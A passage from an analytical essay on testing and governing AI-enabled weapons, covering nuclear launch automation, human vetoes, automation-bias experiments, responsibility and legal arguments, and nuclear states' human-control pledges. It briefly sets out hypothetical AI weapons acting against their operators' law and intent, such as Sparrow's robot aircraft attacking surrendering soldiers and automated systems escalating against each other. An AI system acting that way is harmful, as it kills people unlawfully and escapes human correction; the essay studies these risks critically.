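Davidovic and Regan accept that testing before deployment cannot establish how a learned weapon will perform. They recommend testing it from "cradle to grave", with clear rules about which changes require which tests, so that a small update does not require starting the tests again. Testers would also define an operating envelope, the conditions in which they expect the weapon to work as intended. Where the risks are especially high, Davidovic and Regan favour data from real conditions. Commanders would then field the weapon gradually, as a hospital gives a junior doctor harder cases over time.

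CNAS proposes that engineers, testers and operators agree early on what to measure, because a high technical score may not mean good performance in the field. It also wants the Pentagon to give its testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, including shared models of enemy threats. Shared tools save money and would make results easier to compare, but a mistake in a shared threat model would mislead everyone who used it. CNAS published these proposals in March 2025, two months before Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered the cuts at the Pentagon's testing office.

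Continued testing can catch drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but how quickly depends on how often the system faces a case with a known answer. Suppose a new type of rocket fuel causes a detector to misclassify one launch in 100. If its satellites observe 30 launches a day, the first error should appear within about three days, and engineers can correct the detector before much harm is done. Now suppose the launch machine starts misjudging one serious alarm in 100. At ten alarms a year, the first error would take about ten years to appear, and it would be a false launch if the machine were connected to the missiles.

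Gradual fielding suits interceptors for similar reasons. A commander can first let the software fire at drones over open sea, then at missiles, and later near civilian air routes, and can withdraw permission at any stage. A launch machine could start by giving advice, and its authority to launch could at first be limited to cases in which sensors had already detected nuclear explosions. That limit would rule out many false alarms, but the machine's first use of its authority would still be a full nuclear strike, in conditions that no one had been able to test.

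## Does a human in the loop make the decision safer?

A government could avoid some of these difficulties by requiring a person to approve each launch. In the running example, no more than two false alarms in a million may lead to a launch. If an operator independently rejects 99% of the machine's mistaken recommendations to launch, the machine may make up to two such mistakes in 10,000 alarms, and about 15,000 trials without a failure can show that it meets this limit. If the operator rejects only half, the machine's limit is four in a million, and showing that it meets this limit takes 750,000 trials without a failure.

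An operator who can only veto launches cannot make a false launch more likely than it would be with the machine alone. But a government may accept a worse machine because it is counting on the veto. Suppose it fields one that would launch on two of every 10,000 false alarms, expecting the operator to veto 99% of those launches, but the operator vetoes only half. One false alarm in 10,000 then leads to a launch, and the chance of a false launch over 50 years is about 5%, roughly fifty times the limit.

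The value of the operator's veto depends on how independent the operator's judgement is, and the false alarms that fool the machine may also be the ones most likely to fool the operator. Suppose one in ten of the machine's errors comes from faulty data that the operator also relies on, and the operator accepts all of those. Even if the operator rejects 99% of the rest, about 11% of the errors get through instead of 1%, and testers need about 160,000 trials instead of 15,000.

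### How often people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting advice from a machine that deserves trust. The largest experiment on both in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

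Each participant had to identify ten aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, and some features were hidden. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right, and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still undergoing tests.

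Participants switched after 23% of the recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 19% for people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% for those with some familiarity, and fell to 22% for those most familiar with it. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much.

Switching wasn't always a mistake, though, since about half the advice was right. The participants also had good reason to take advice, because they could hardly do the task themselves. With no time limit, they correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, which is barely better than guessing.

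Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice about the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%. If a launch operator accepted the machine's errors at the cadets' rate, testers would need about 125,000 trials.

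Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it. The estimate adjusts for the cadets' greater skill at the task and greater knowledge of AI, but they also took the survey three years later, when AI was much more familiar. Some participants in both groups had given the wrong answer before the AI agreed with it, so the rates would be higher among people whose first answer was right.

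Operators may be less careful with a machine they believe is well tested. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as sensible, and it would be if the description indicated greater accuracy, but in the experiment the advisers described this way were wrong as often as the others. A launch machine that had passed 15,000 trials without a failure would give its operators even more reason to defer to it. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier studies, which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

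*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people deferred far more in simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say from memory which mark it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, and the participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

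When the robot disagreed, the participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the laboratory (135 people) and 67% online (423 people). Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes. Making it less human had little effect. People still reversed 65% of the time when a plain machine gave its assessment in a text box.

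Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task was nothing like real military identification and that the participants had no military expertise. But like people assessing a nuclear warning, the participants were unsure of what they had seen and could not look again. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see the AI's advice, or showing it only on request. Recording an answer before seeing the advice is evidently not enough, since every participant had done that.

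Long experience with an adviser may not make people more independent either. For *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a command-centre simulation. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. When those 30 received the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, 28 changed it again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes weren't errors, but they suggest that the most recent advice has a lot of influence. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, so a government could not restore an operator's independence just by having an officer pass on the machine's recommendation.

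People can keep making a machine's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI continued to make its mistakes when they later classified images without it. A backup crew trained on the launch machine's past judgements might therefore repeat its errors, even if the crew worked in a separate building with its own screens.

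### How much of the decision is the person's?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to a joint decision. Let *Y* be the machine's recommendation and *X* the person's decision. Entropy, written H, measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is. The person's share of the decision is

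H(*X* | *Y*) / H(*X*),

which is the uncertainty about the decision for someone who knows the recommendation, divided by the uncertainty for someone who doesn't. Suppose a weapon recommends firing half the time. If the operator always agrees, the share is zero. If the operator overrides one recommendation in 100, whether to fire or to hold fire, the share is 8%, and if the operator overrides one in ten, it is 47%.

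Douer and Meyer then calculate the share for an ideal operator, who knows how reliable the machine is and makes the best possible use of all the information. The result depends mainly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. They measure this ability as sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between the average readings from the two kinds of object. When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20%. When it is more than three times the operator's, the share is close to zero, even though the operator still makes the final decision on every shot.

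The operator's share can rise again if the operator and the machine's designers disagree about which errors are worse. In one example with a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the share was under 10% when they agreed but could reach 40–50% when they required very different strengths of evidence before firing. An officer who feared a false launch far more than the designers did could therefore affect the outcome, even with much poorer evidence than the machine had.

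The model measures the operator's influence rather than safety, so an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%. The model also leaves out time, so it gives the same score to an operator who must approve a launch and one who can only stop it. With a few minutes' warning, that difference could decide whether a war starts, because an undecided operator prevents a launch that needs approval but permits one that goes ahead unless stopped.

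*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model in a laboratory. Sixty students judged whether rectangles came from a group of long or short ones, with a red or green light as advice. Some students had a sensitivity (ability to tell the two groups apart) of only 1 and received advice from a system with a sensitivity of 2.3. According to the model, they should have contributed about 12% of the decision, but they contributed 46%. Their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, so they would have done better by always following the light. Students who were as good as the system reached 2.6 with its help, better than either alone.

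These students trusted the machine too little, while Holbrook's participants trusted it too much. The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right, which Holbrook's participants did not, but the weaker students still overrated themselves. Because people can err in either direction, a government can't take an average rejection rate from the literature and use it in the operator calculation. It would have to measure the rate for its own operators using its own machine.

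### Targeting software in use

Armies already use software that recommends targets for people to approve. The American system Maven combines data from many sensors and identifies possible targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. In the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, Maven reportedly cut the time needed to get information to commanders from hours or days to minutes, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

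These figures are good evidence of speed, but they do not measure how often reviewers caught a wrong recommendation. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, each is responsible for a hundred times as many targets, so each target gets less attention unless the software makes checking much faster.

According to early reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that searched for suspected fighters in Gaza, had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the most important human decision before any operator looked at a name. An operator may check each recommendation carefully and still approve many wrong ones if the rules require only weak evidence.

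### Approval within a few minutes

A person's approval is a formality unless they have time, independent information, training, the authority to refuse and some assurance that they won't be punished for refusing. When there are only a few minutes of warning, some of these conditions are much harder to meet than others.

People have time to check some warnings before deciding whether to retaliate. In November 1979, American officers dismissed the false warning in less than six minutes. A check like that fits within the 15 minutes that a submarine-launched missile might allow, but finding out why a real rocket is rising from an unexpected place may take longer. AI could help by speeding up the earlier steps. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior White House official for arms control, says that faster detection could give a president more time for a prudent decision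 and that a few minutes matter a lot. The president gains that time only if the military doesn't move the deadline forward.

Extra minutes help an operator little if all their information comes from the machine. The operator also needs a separate source, as Petrov and the officers in 1979 had. Designers have to provide raw data that the machine hasn't filtered before a crisis, because no one can arrange it during one.

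Saltini and Pan object to relying on a human in the loop partly because an error can pass unnoticed through several connected systems before anything reaches the person who decides. Without a limit on the total risk of a false launch, they write, a promise to keep humans in the loop offers "little more than an illusion of safety". They would judge people and machines together by the result. They compare this to requiring that a skydiver's parachute open above 5,000 feet, without specifying whether a cord or an automatic device must open it.

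Their argument against relying on the operator alone is convincing, but it doesn't show that a government could do without one. They acknowledge that their methods estimate human and organisational failures poorly, and that this is why reactor regulators still require several layers of protection.

Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, because there may be no time to ask in a crisis. Disclosure would help a president who had hours to decide, but a president with ten minutes left would have a reason to doubt the assessment and no way to resolve that doubt.

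Operators can train long before any alarm, so a short warning time doesn't rule out training. But if the machine wrongly recommends a launch on two in 10,000 false alarms, and there are ten false alarms a year, it will make a wrong recommendation about once in 500 years. Operators would see only correct recommendations throughout their careers, which would teach them to stop checking. Trainers would have to include false recommendations in exercises, mixed with simulated real attacks so that an operator couldn't get a perfect score by always refusing.

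The exercises could also measure how often operators reject false recommendations. If operators rejected all of 300 false recommendations, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that they accept no more than 1%. One operator tested once a month would need 25 years to reach 300, so trainers would have to pool results from many people. Operators who know they are in an exercise may also be more sceptical than they would be in a war. If the president makes the final decision, trainers would need the president's rejection rate, but Lowther and McGiffin say that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises.

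A law or regulation can give an operator the authority to refuse, but the rules must also specify what happens after a refusal. If the decision then passes to a more senior officer who sees the same screen, the refusal delays the launch without adding any evidence. The rules must also cover an operator who doesn't answer. If silence counts as approval, a broken telephone line could remove the human check just when the data are least reliable.

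Protection from punishment is the hardest condition to reconcile with nuclear command. A state that wants its threat to be believed cannot let missile crews refuse valid orders at will. It can more easily protect the officers who assess warnings, because reporting low confidence that an attack is real is part of their job, not disobedience. This is a good reason to place the main human check at the assessment, before anyone has issued an order. Even there, an officer who dismisses a real attack could expect far more blame than one who passes on a false alarm that someone else later catches. A commander could reduce the resulting pressure to pass on doubtful warnings by reviewing both errors in the same way.

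### Certifying the weapon instead

Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks requiring human control of each attack is the wrong way to seek safety. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that people are very likely to make mistakes when they are under time pressure and have too much information, with not enough of it reliable. She therefore considers asking them to approve or abort an attack at the last moment a poor form of control.

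She describes two disasters with people in the loop. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Someone on the aircraft directing the fighters had cleared the helicopters to enter the area but had not told the controller speaking to the pilots. One investigation found that 130 human errors had contributed. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse, and the officials who reviewed the target missed the mistake.

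Cummings would therefore have a senior official certify in advance that the target was legitimate, and under what conditions. Engineers would also certify in advance that the weapon could identify and attack it better than people could in similar circumstances. She also wants manufacturers to lose their legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents. Cruise missiles aimed at buildings already met her standard in 2019, but weapons that used machine learning to recognise moving targets did not, and she thought human control of those was still essential.

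Her argument works well for interceptors, because testers can compare software and crews on the same recorded tracks. They have no such comparison for judging whether a nuclear attack is real, so her argument supports a launch machine much less strongly. Without an operator, that machine would also have to meet the false-launch limit by itself, and showing that it does would again take the 1.5 million trials.

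The embassy case also weakens her argument a little, because the mistake happened during the careful advance review that she prefers. Reviewing a decision early removes the time pressure, but it doesn't make the reviewers' information correct.

### What the check costs

A person who rejects false launches will also refuse some valid ones. Suppose the operator's evidence separates real attacks from the machine's errors by 2.3 standard deviations, the same sensitivity as the better students in Douer and Meyer's experiment. If that evidence follows a normal curve, an operator strict enough to reject 99% of false launches would refuse about 51% of valid ones. Rejecting 99% of false launches while accepting 99% of valid ones would require a separation of about 4.65 standard deviations.

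Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians failed to follow correct advice in about 44% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. It therefore probably exaggerates how often an officer would refuse a sound recommendation.

Refusing half of all valid orders need not ruin deterrence. In the earlier example with an attacker and a defender, a 49% chance of retaliation was far more than enough to deter a peacetime attack, but not enough in a severe crisis, when the attacker expected to be hit first. A refusal also matters less if submarines can still retaliate the next day.

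For interceptors, a veto on every shot may do more harm than good even if the operator is excellent. Take the detector whose reports of an attack are right 9% of the time, and an operator who judges 99% of both real and false reports correctly. If a correct shot saves 100,000 people, wrongly refusing 1% of correct shots loses an average of 90 lives per report. If one wrong shot in 100 would bring down an airliner with 300 people aboard, stopping 99% of wrong shots saves an average of fewer than three lives per report. Any delay while the operator decides further weakens the case for the veto.

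For an interceptor in orbit, however, the veto would save more lives than it loses. In the earlier example, each wrong shot by such an interceptor kills about 100,000 people on average, because it might start a nuclear war. The same veto would then save about 90,000 lives per report on average and still lose only 90. But the interceptor has only a few minutes to reach its target, so its operator may have the least time to use the veto, even though it is most valuable here.

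## If the tests were good enough, would a human still be needed?

So far, the main reason for keeping a person in the decision has been that they might catch mistakes. Many critics of autonomous weapons would still object even if tests somehow showed that a machine made fewer mistakes than any crew or president. Some think a person must answer for each killing or weigh it beforehand, and some think only a person can apply the law. Others worry about what would happen if both sides had such machines.

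### Who answers for a wrongful killing

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines a robot aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It detected the surrender and attacked anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would have been a burden. A pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when a robot does it.

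The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it will do things they could not have predicted, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as officers do when they fire artillery that may land off target. But the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less the officer controls, and at some point blaming the officer becomes unfair. Nobody can punish the machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong. He compares this to using child soldiers, who can make decisions but are too young to be responsible for them.

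Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony, whose rebel army in Uganda abducted and armed children, was plainly responsible for the killings the children carried out. Anyone who gives a weapon to someone unfit to use it is responsible for the result.

Simpson and Müller would divide the blame as engineers do for a bridge. A public authority sets a "tolerance level", which is how reliable the bridge must be. If a seven-tonne truck brings down a bridge marked for five tonnes, the driver is to blame, and if the concrete contains too much sand, the builder is. If the bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, perhaps nobody is. For an autonomous weapon, regulators would decide how often it may hit civilians by mistake, engineers would have to meet that standard, and commanders would have to stay within the approved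 conditions. Some wrongful deaths would still be nobody's fault, which Simpson and Müller accept only if civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human force and the risk is as low as technology allows.

This is a good answer for weapons that exist today. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, similarly notes that a machine has no criminal intent, but somebody decided to switch it on. But convicting that person may be difficult. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, pointed out in a 2013 report that commanders are traditionally liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew, or should have known, about it in advance. An officer who doesn't understand the program may have no way to know. Heyns suggested assigning responsibility before each use, fitting the weapons with recorders and reviewing every lethal attack afterwards.

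Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a way to assign responsibility. A commander could sign an "advance control directive" for a weapon, much as patients sign directives about the treatment they want if they become unable to decide. The commander would first work through simulated missions, slowed down for weapons that act in milliseconds and sped up for those that patrol for weeks. A court would then have a signed document naming the commander. But Devitt also counts being able to foresee the consequences as a condition of responsibility, and nobody can foresee a situation that the simulations left out.

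A president who chose nuclear responses in advance, as Lowther and McGiffin propose, would in effect be signing such a directive. Unlike a patient's directive, which concerns the patient's own body, the president's would concern millions of other people. In one respect, responsibility would be clearer than in Sparrow's case, because everyone would know which leader had approved the machine.

Simpson and Müller's conditions are much harder for a launch machine to meet, though. People in the target country would have to be safer with the machine than without it, which depends on how much it improves deterrence, and no test of the machine can measure that. If the machine met its limit of two false launches per million alarms and then launched by mistake, the scheme might also leave nobody to blame for millions of deaths. Simpson and Müller allow for this by setting the tolerance at zero when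 a failure would be too serious to permit at all, so that somebody is normally to blame for every failure. No machine can meet a tolerance of zero, so a leader who switched one on would have to accept the blame for any false launch, however good the tests had been. That seems right, although there might be no court left to try the leader.

### Whether a person must weigh each death

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, would not accept any test score as sufficient. He argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that taking a human life requires an informed, considered human decision in each use of force. The person deciding must be trained, informed, accountable and have time to deliberate. Heyns called the question of whether machines may decide to kill "an overriding consideration". He argued that if it is inherently wrong to let them decide, no other consideration could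 justify using them, even proof that they save lives on average. Human Rights Watch objects that the machines' algorithms would reduce people to data points.

The usual reply is that the victims of ordinary weapons get no such consideration either. A gunner shelling a hillside does not weigh the life of each person on it, and a soldier who lays a mine doesn't know who will step on it. The philosopher and Swiss diplomat Ariadna Pop developed this reply in *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018), on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. If people have dignity because they can make their own choices, every weapon that kills them violates it. If dignity means that humans rank above other things, and nothing lower may kill them, a death from a bacterial infection violates it too.

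Sparrow addressed mines in 2007, when he wrote that they and weapons of mass destruction are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. Artillery is a harder case for him, but an officer who orders a barrage at least chooses the place and time and has reasons for thinking that enemy soldiers are there. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow argues that even in war people must treat their enemies as persons, and that an autonomous weapon prevents this because nobody decides whether the target should live. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* adds that the objection concerns what people owe one another as moral agents, not whether death by machine is worse for the victim.

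In *Robots and Respect*, a reply to Sparrow, Jenkins and Purves (2016) call the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. They also suggest that if a country could permissibly send soldiers, sending machines instead would be consistent with respect if the machines would kill fewer civilians.

Their second point is more damaging. Suppose soldiers clearing a village would kill ten civilians by mistake and machines would kill five. Anyone who insists on using the soldiers accepts five more deaths so that a person can make the decisions, even though a frightened soldier in a firefight may give those decisions little thought. The villagers would probably not agree to that. Dignity is a better reason to prefer human decisions when they lead to few or no extra deaths than to insist on them however many people die.

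Autonomous weapons may also affect the people who use them. *Crimes of Dispassion* contends that autonomous killing dehumanises users as well as targets and erodes users' moral restraint. If so, a weapon that makes fewer mistakes per attack could still kill more civilians because its owners would attack more often, and testers who counted only errors per attack would miss this.

The dignity argument barely applies to interceptors, because they target missiles. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) accordingly calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

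If the argument is sound, nuclear retaliation is wrong whether a human or a machine orders it, which is more than the argument's supporters need to show. Nobody weighs each death in a nuclear strike, and a president who picks from a list of options with ten minutes left does not meet Asaro's conditions either. Adding a human decision therefore would not make the strike acceptable. However, a person could still decide not to order it, which is a different and better reason to involve one.

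### Whether a machine could obey the law

Three rules of the law of armed conflict matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take every feasible step to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapons.

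The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines might follow these rules better than people do. He has proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would encode the law and the commander's orders as constraints and block any action that broke them. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot out of fear, but a machine has no life to protect, so it could move closer and fire only if someone fired at it. It could also keep an honest record. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Heyns accepted that if machines did follow the rules better, commanders might have a legal duty to use them.

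Asaro replies that these rules are unlike the rules of chess. For example, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, which ICRC guidance defines by three conditions. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. A man digging beside a road at night could be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch, and the difference lies partly in what he intends. Proportionality is harder still, because the value of a target changes. Destroying a bridge may bring a large military advantage an hour before enemy tanks cross it and very little an hour afterwards.

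This is a problem for the testers as well as for the machine. Lawyers judge proportionality by what a reasonable military commander would have done, so testers would have to know that to mark the machine's decisions right or wrong. In practice, they could measure only how often the machine agreed with a panel of officers and lawyers, who would sometimes disagree with one another.

Asaro also has an objection that would apply even to a machine that passed every test. He thinks the law requires combatants to deliberate about the lives at stake, and that a machine reaching the same answers by calculation would not meet that requirement. Arkin's supporters can fairly answer that the law exists to protect civilians, who care more about whether they are bombed than about how someone reached the decision. That answer is strongest where the rules are clear and the setting is simple. As Sparrow notes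 in *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), even anti-personnel mines can defend a site that is marked and fenced off from civilians. Similarly, Heyns thought a robot that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, but that it might not if it had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. Some experts he cited would leave proportionality to commanders, at least at first, and let machines handle other parts of the decision.

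Nuclear retaliation may be unlawful even when a person orders it. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict. It could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. A strike on isolated missile silos would be easier to justify legally than one on a city, but many of the silos might be empty by the time a state retaliated.

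Supporters of a launch machine would have to choose whether to give it an ethical governor. A governor that applied the law faithfully might block any strike that would kill a million civilians for little military gain, and an enemy who knew this would have less to fear. Without the governor, the machine would carry out orders that an officer might have refused as unlawful. The commitment argument holds that a machine would retaliate when a person might not, so it is hard to combine with Arkin's argument that a machine would hold back in cases where a person might strike.

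### When both sides have machines

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. According to the market regulator's report, a trading program had sold a large holding within 20 minutes, a sale that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency programs, which buy and sell far faster than people can, then interacted with it and drove prices down. That account is disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior official said his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions that led to the crash. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

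He sees the same danger in weapons. Competing firms keep their programs secret from one another because a rival who can predict a program can exploit it. Armed forces have even more reason for secrecy. Each side can therefore test its own system thoroughly and still not know how the two systems will interact.

To see why, suppose country A's system sends up *a* aircraft for every one it detects on B's side, and B's system sends up *b* for every one of A's. Each full exchange multiplies the number of B's aircraft by *ab*. The confrontation dies down if *ab* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

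Let *a* be 1.2. When A's engineers test their system against ten aircraft that do not react, it sends up 12 and stops, which looks harmless. If *b* is 0.8, then *ab* is 0.96 and the number of aircraft slowly falls with each exchange. If *b* is also 1.2, then *ab* is 1.44, and B's ten aircraft become more than 380 after ten exchanges. A's engineers can measure *a* precisely, but the outcome also depends on *b*, which B keeps secret.

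Generals can escalate in the same way, so people are no guarantee against this, but they are slower. Ten exchanges between military staffs might take ten days, during which the two governments could talk, while ten exchanges between machines might take ten seconds. Engineers can try many values of *b* in simulation, or cap the number of aircraft their system may send. Both would help, but the enemy may respond in a way nobody simulated, or exploit a cap it has discovered.

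Stock exchanges now have "circuit breakers" that halt trading when a price falls too fast. They tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. A market has a regulator with power over every trader, but as Scharre points out, nobody in a war can halt both sides. Even a telephone line between the capitals may be of little use. The Soviet Union could have used one in September 1983 to ask whether the United States had launched missiles, but it would have had no reason to believe a denial.

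Two launch machines would roughly double the risk of a war by mistake, even if neither made the other more likely to err, because a false launch by either would lead the other to retaliate correctly. If each met the limit of 1 in 50,000 a year, the combined risk would be about 1 in 25,000 a year.

The machines' influence on each other could be much worse. Suppose A's machine responds to an alarm by raising the readiness of its missiles. B's machine treats this as evidence of preparation for war, so it raises its starting estimate of the chance of an attack and readies its own missiles. A's machine then reacts to that. If the exchange pushed the estimate to one in ten, a report of an attack that had a 9% chance of being right in the earlier example would appear to have a 99% chance, roughly the threshold for retaliation. The next false alarm could then start a war, even though neither machine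 had become worse at reading its sensors.

A machine would avoid most of this danger if it waited for nuclear explosions before launching, or if its starting estimate came from people who had other evidence and did not mistake the enemy's automatic reactions for a decision to attack.

### What better tests would change

Better tests would weaken the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, because that claim is about performance. They would also narrow the responsibility gap, because commanders who know how a weapon behaves can more fairly be held responsible for using it. They would help less with proportionality, where experts may disagree about the right answer, and with opposing systems, where the outcome depends as much on the enemy as on the system being tested.

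Good test results would not weaken the dignity argument, or Asaro's view that the law requires a person to deliberate. Campaigners who rely on error rates therefore risk losing their case as the technology improves. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* advises in its full title to "put human dignity first", and this risk is a good reason to do so. But evidence that machines would save lives would not weaken these arguments either, and their supporters have to be willing to accept that.

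For nuclear retaliation, the most important argument that testing doesn't address is that a person can refuse. Suppose the attack is real, the machine has identified it correctly, and retaliating would kill millions of people without saving the country. A president or an officer could still decide not to retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin would see this as a weakness in the deterrent, while someone who thinks such a strike would be a crime would see it as the best reason to keep a human in the decision. Testing can show whether the machine launches when its designers intended, but it can't settle whether a launch would be right in those circumstances.

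## What have nuclear states promised about human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, updated in July 2026, collects their statements and has no entry for Israel or North Korea. The main commitments are:

| Who and when | Commitment | What it leaves open |
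|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Whether anyone must check what AI tells the political leader |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are critical, and how much involvement is enough |
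| United States, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same actions | The same |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Everything before and after the decision |
| US Congress, December 2024 | AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use | How the president reaches the decision |
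| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Which systems are relevant |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The information behind the decisions |
| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | What makes a role decisive |
| United States, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | How many of the steps need a person |

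All but one of these promises are statements of policy, which a government can drop or reinterpret without breaking any law, and none is a treaty. The exception is section 1638 of the annual US defence act. A president cannot repeal it alone, but Congress wrote it as a description of American policy and used the word "should", so it is doubtful that anyone could enforce it in court.

### What the wording rules out

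All these commitments seem to exclude a machine that decides on nuclear war entirely by itself. They less clearly exclude Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, in which the president would choose the response in advance and switch the system on. A supporter could argue that these steps make it compatible with the statement by Presidents Biden and Xi. It might even comply with the American law, if the president's advance choice counts as a decision and missile crews still carry out the order.

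The joint statement of August 2022 is the hardest to reconcile with the automatic mode. It promises human control over "all actions critical to" informing the decision. Those surely include judging whether an attack is under way, which no person would do in that mode. The Trump administration's 2026 version is slightly looser. It keeps "informing" but drops "all actions critical to", so a government could claim to have met it with one person somewhere in the process. The change may only be editorial.

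China's account of the Biden and Xi meeting was slightly more explicit than the American one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) quotes it as calling for human control "instead of AI". China's later white paper covers weapons in general, not nuclear weapons specifically.

Russia's promise would be easy to keep. If Perimeter is still on duty, Moscow could say that human judgment is decisive because a leader has to switch the system on. In 2024, Russia also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear definition in international law. That objection is reasonable, but "decisive role" has no clear definition either.

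Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear states to endorse it, but this is not quite a promise of its own. However, it joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The blueprint repeats the three Western powers' wording.

North Korea, by contrast, adopted a law in September 2022 that provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its nuclear command. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would act on standing orders. At the United Nations, North Korea and Russia voted against general resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. No other state did so in 2024, but Israel and the United States joined them in 2025. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it can't easily make a promise about controlling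 them.

### A demand that no nuclear power supported

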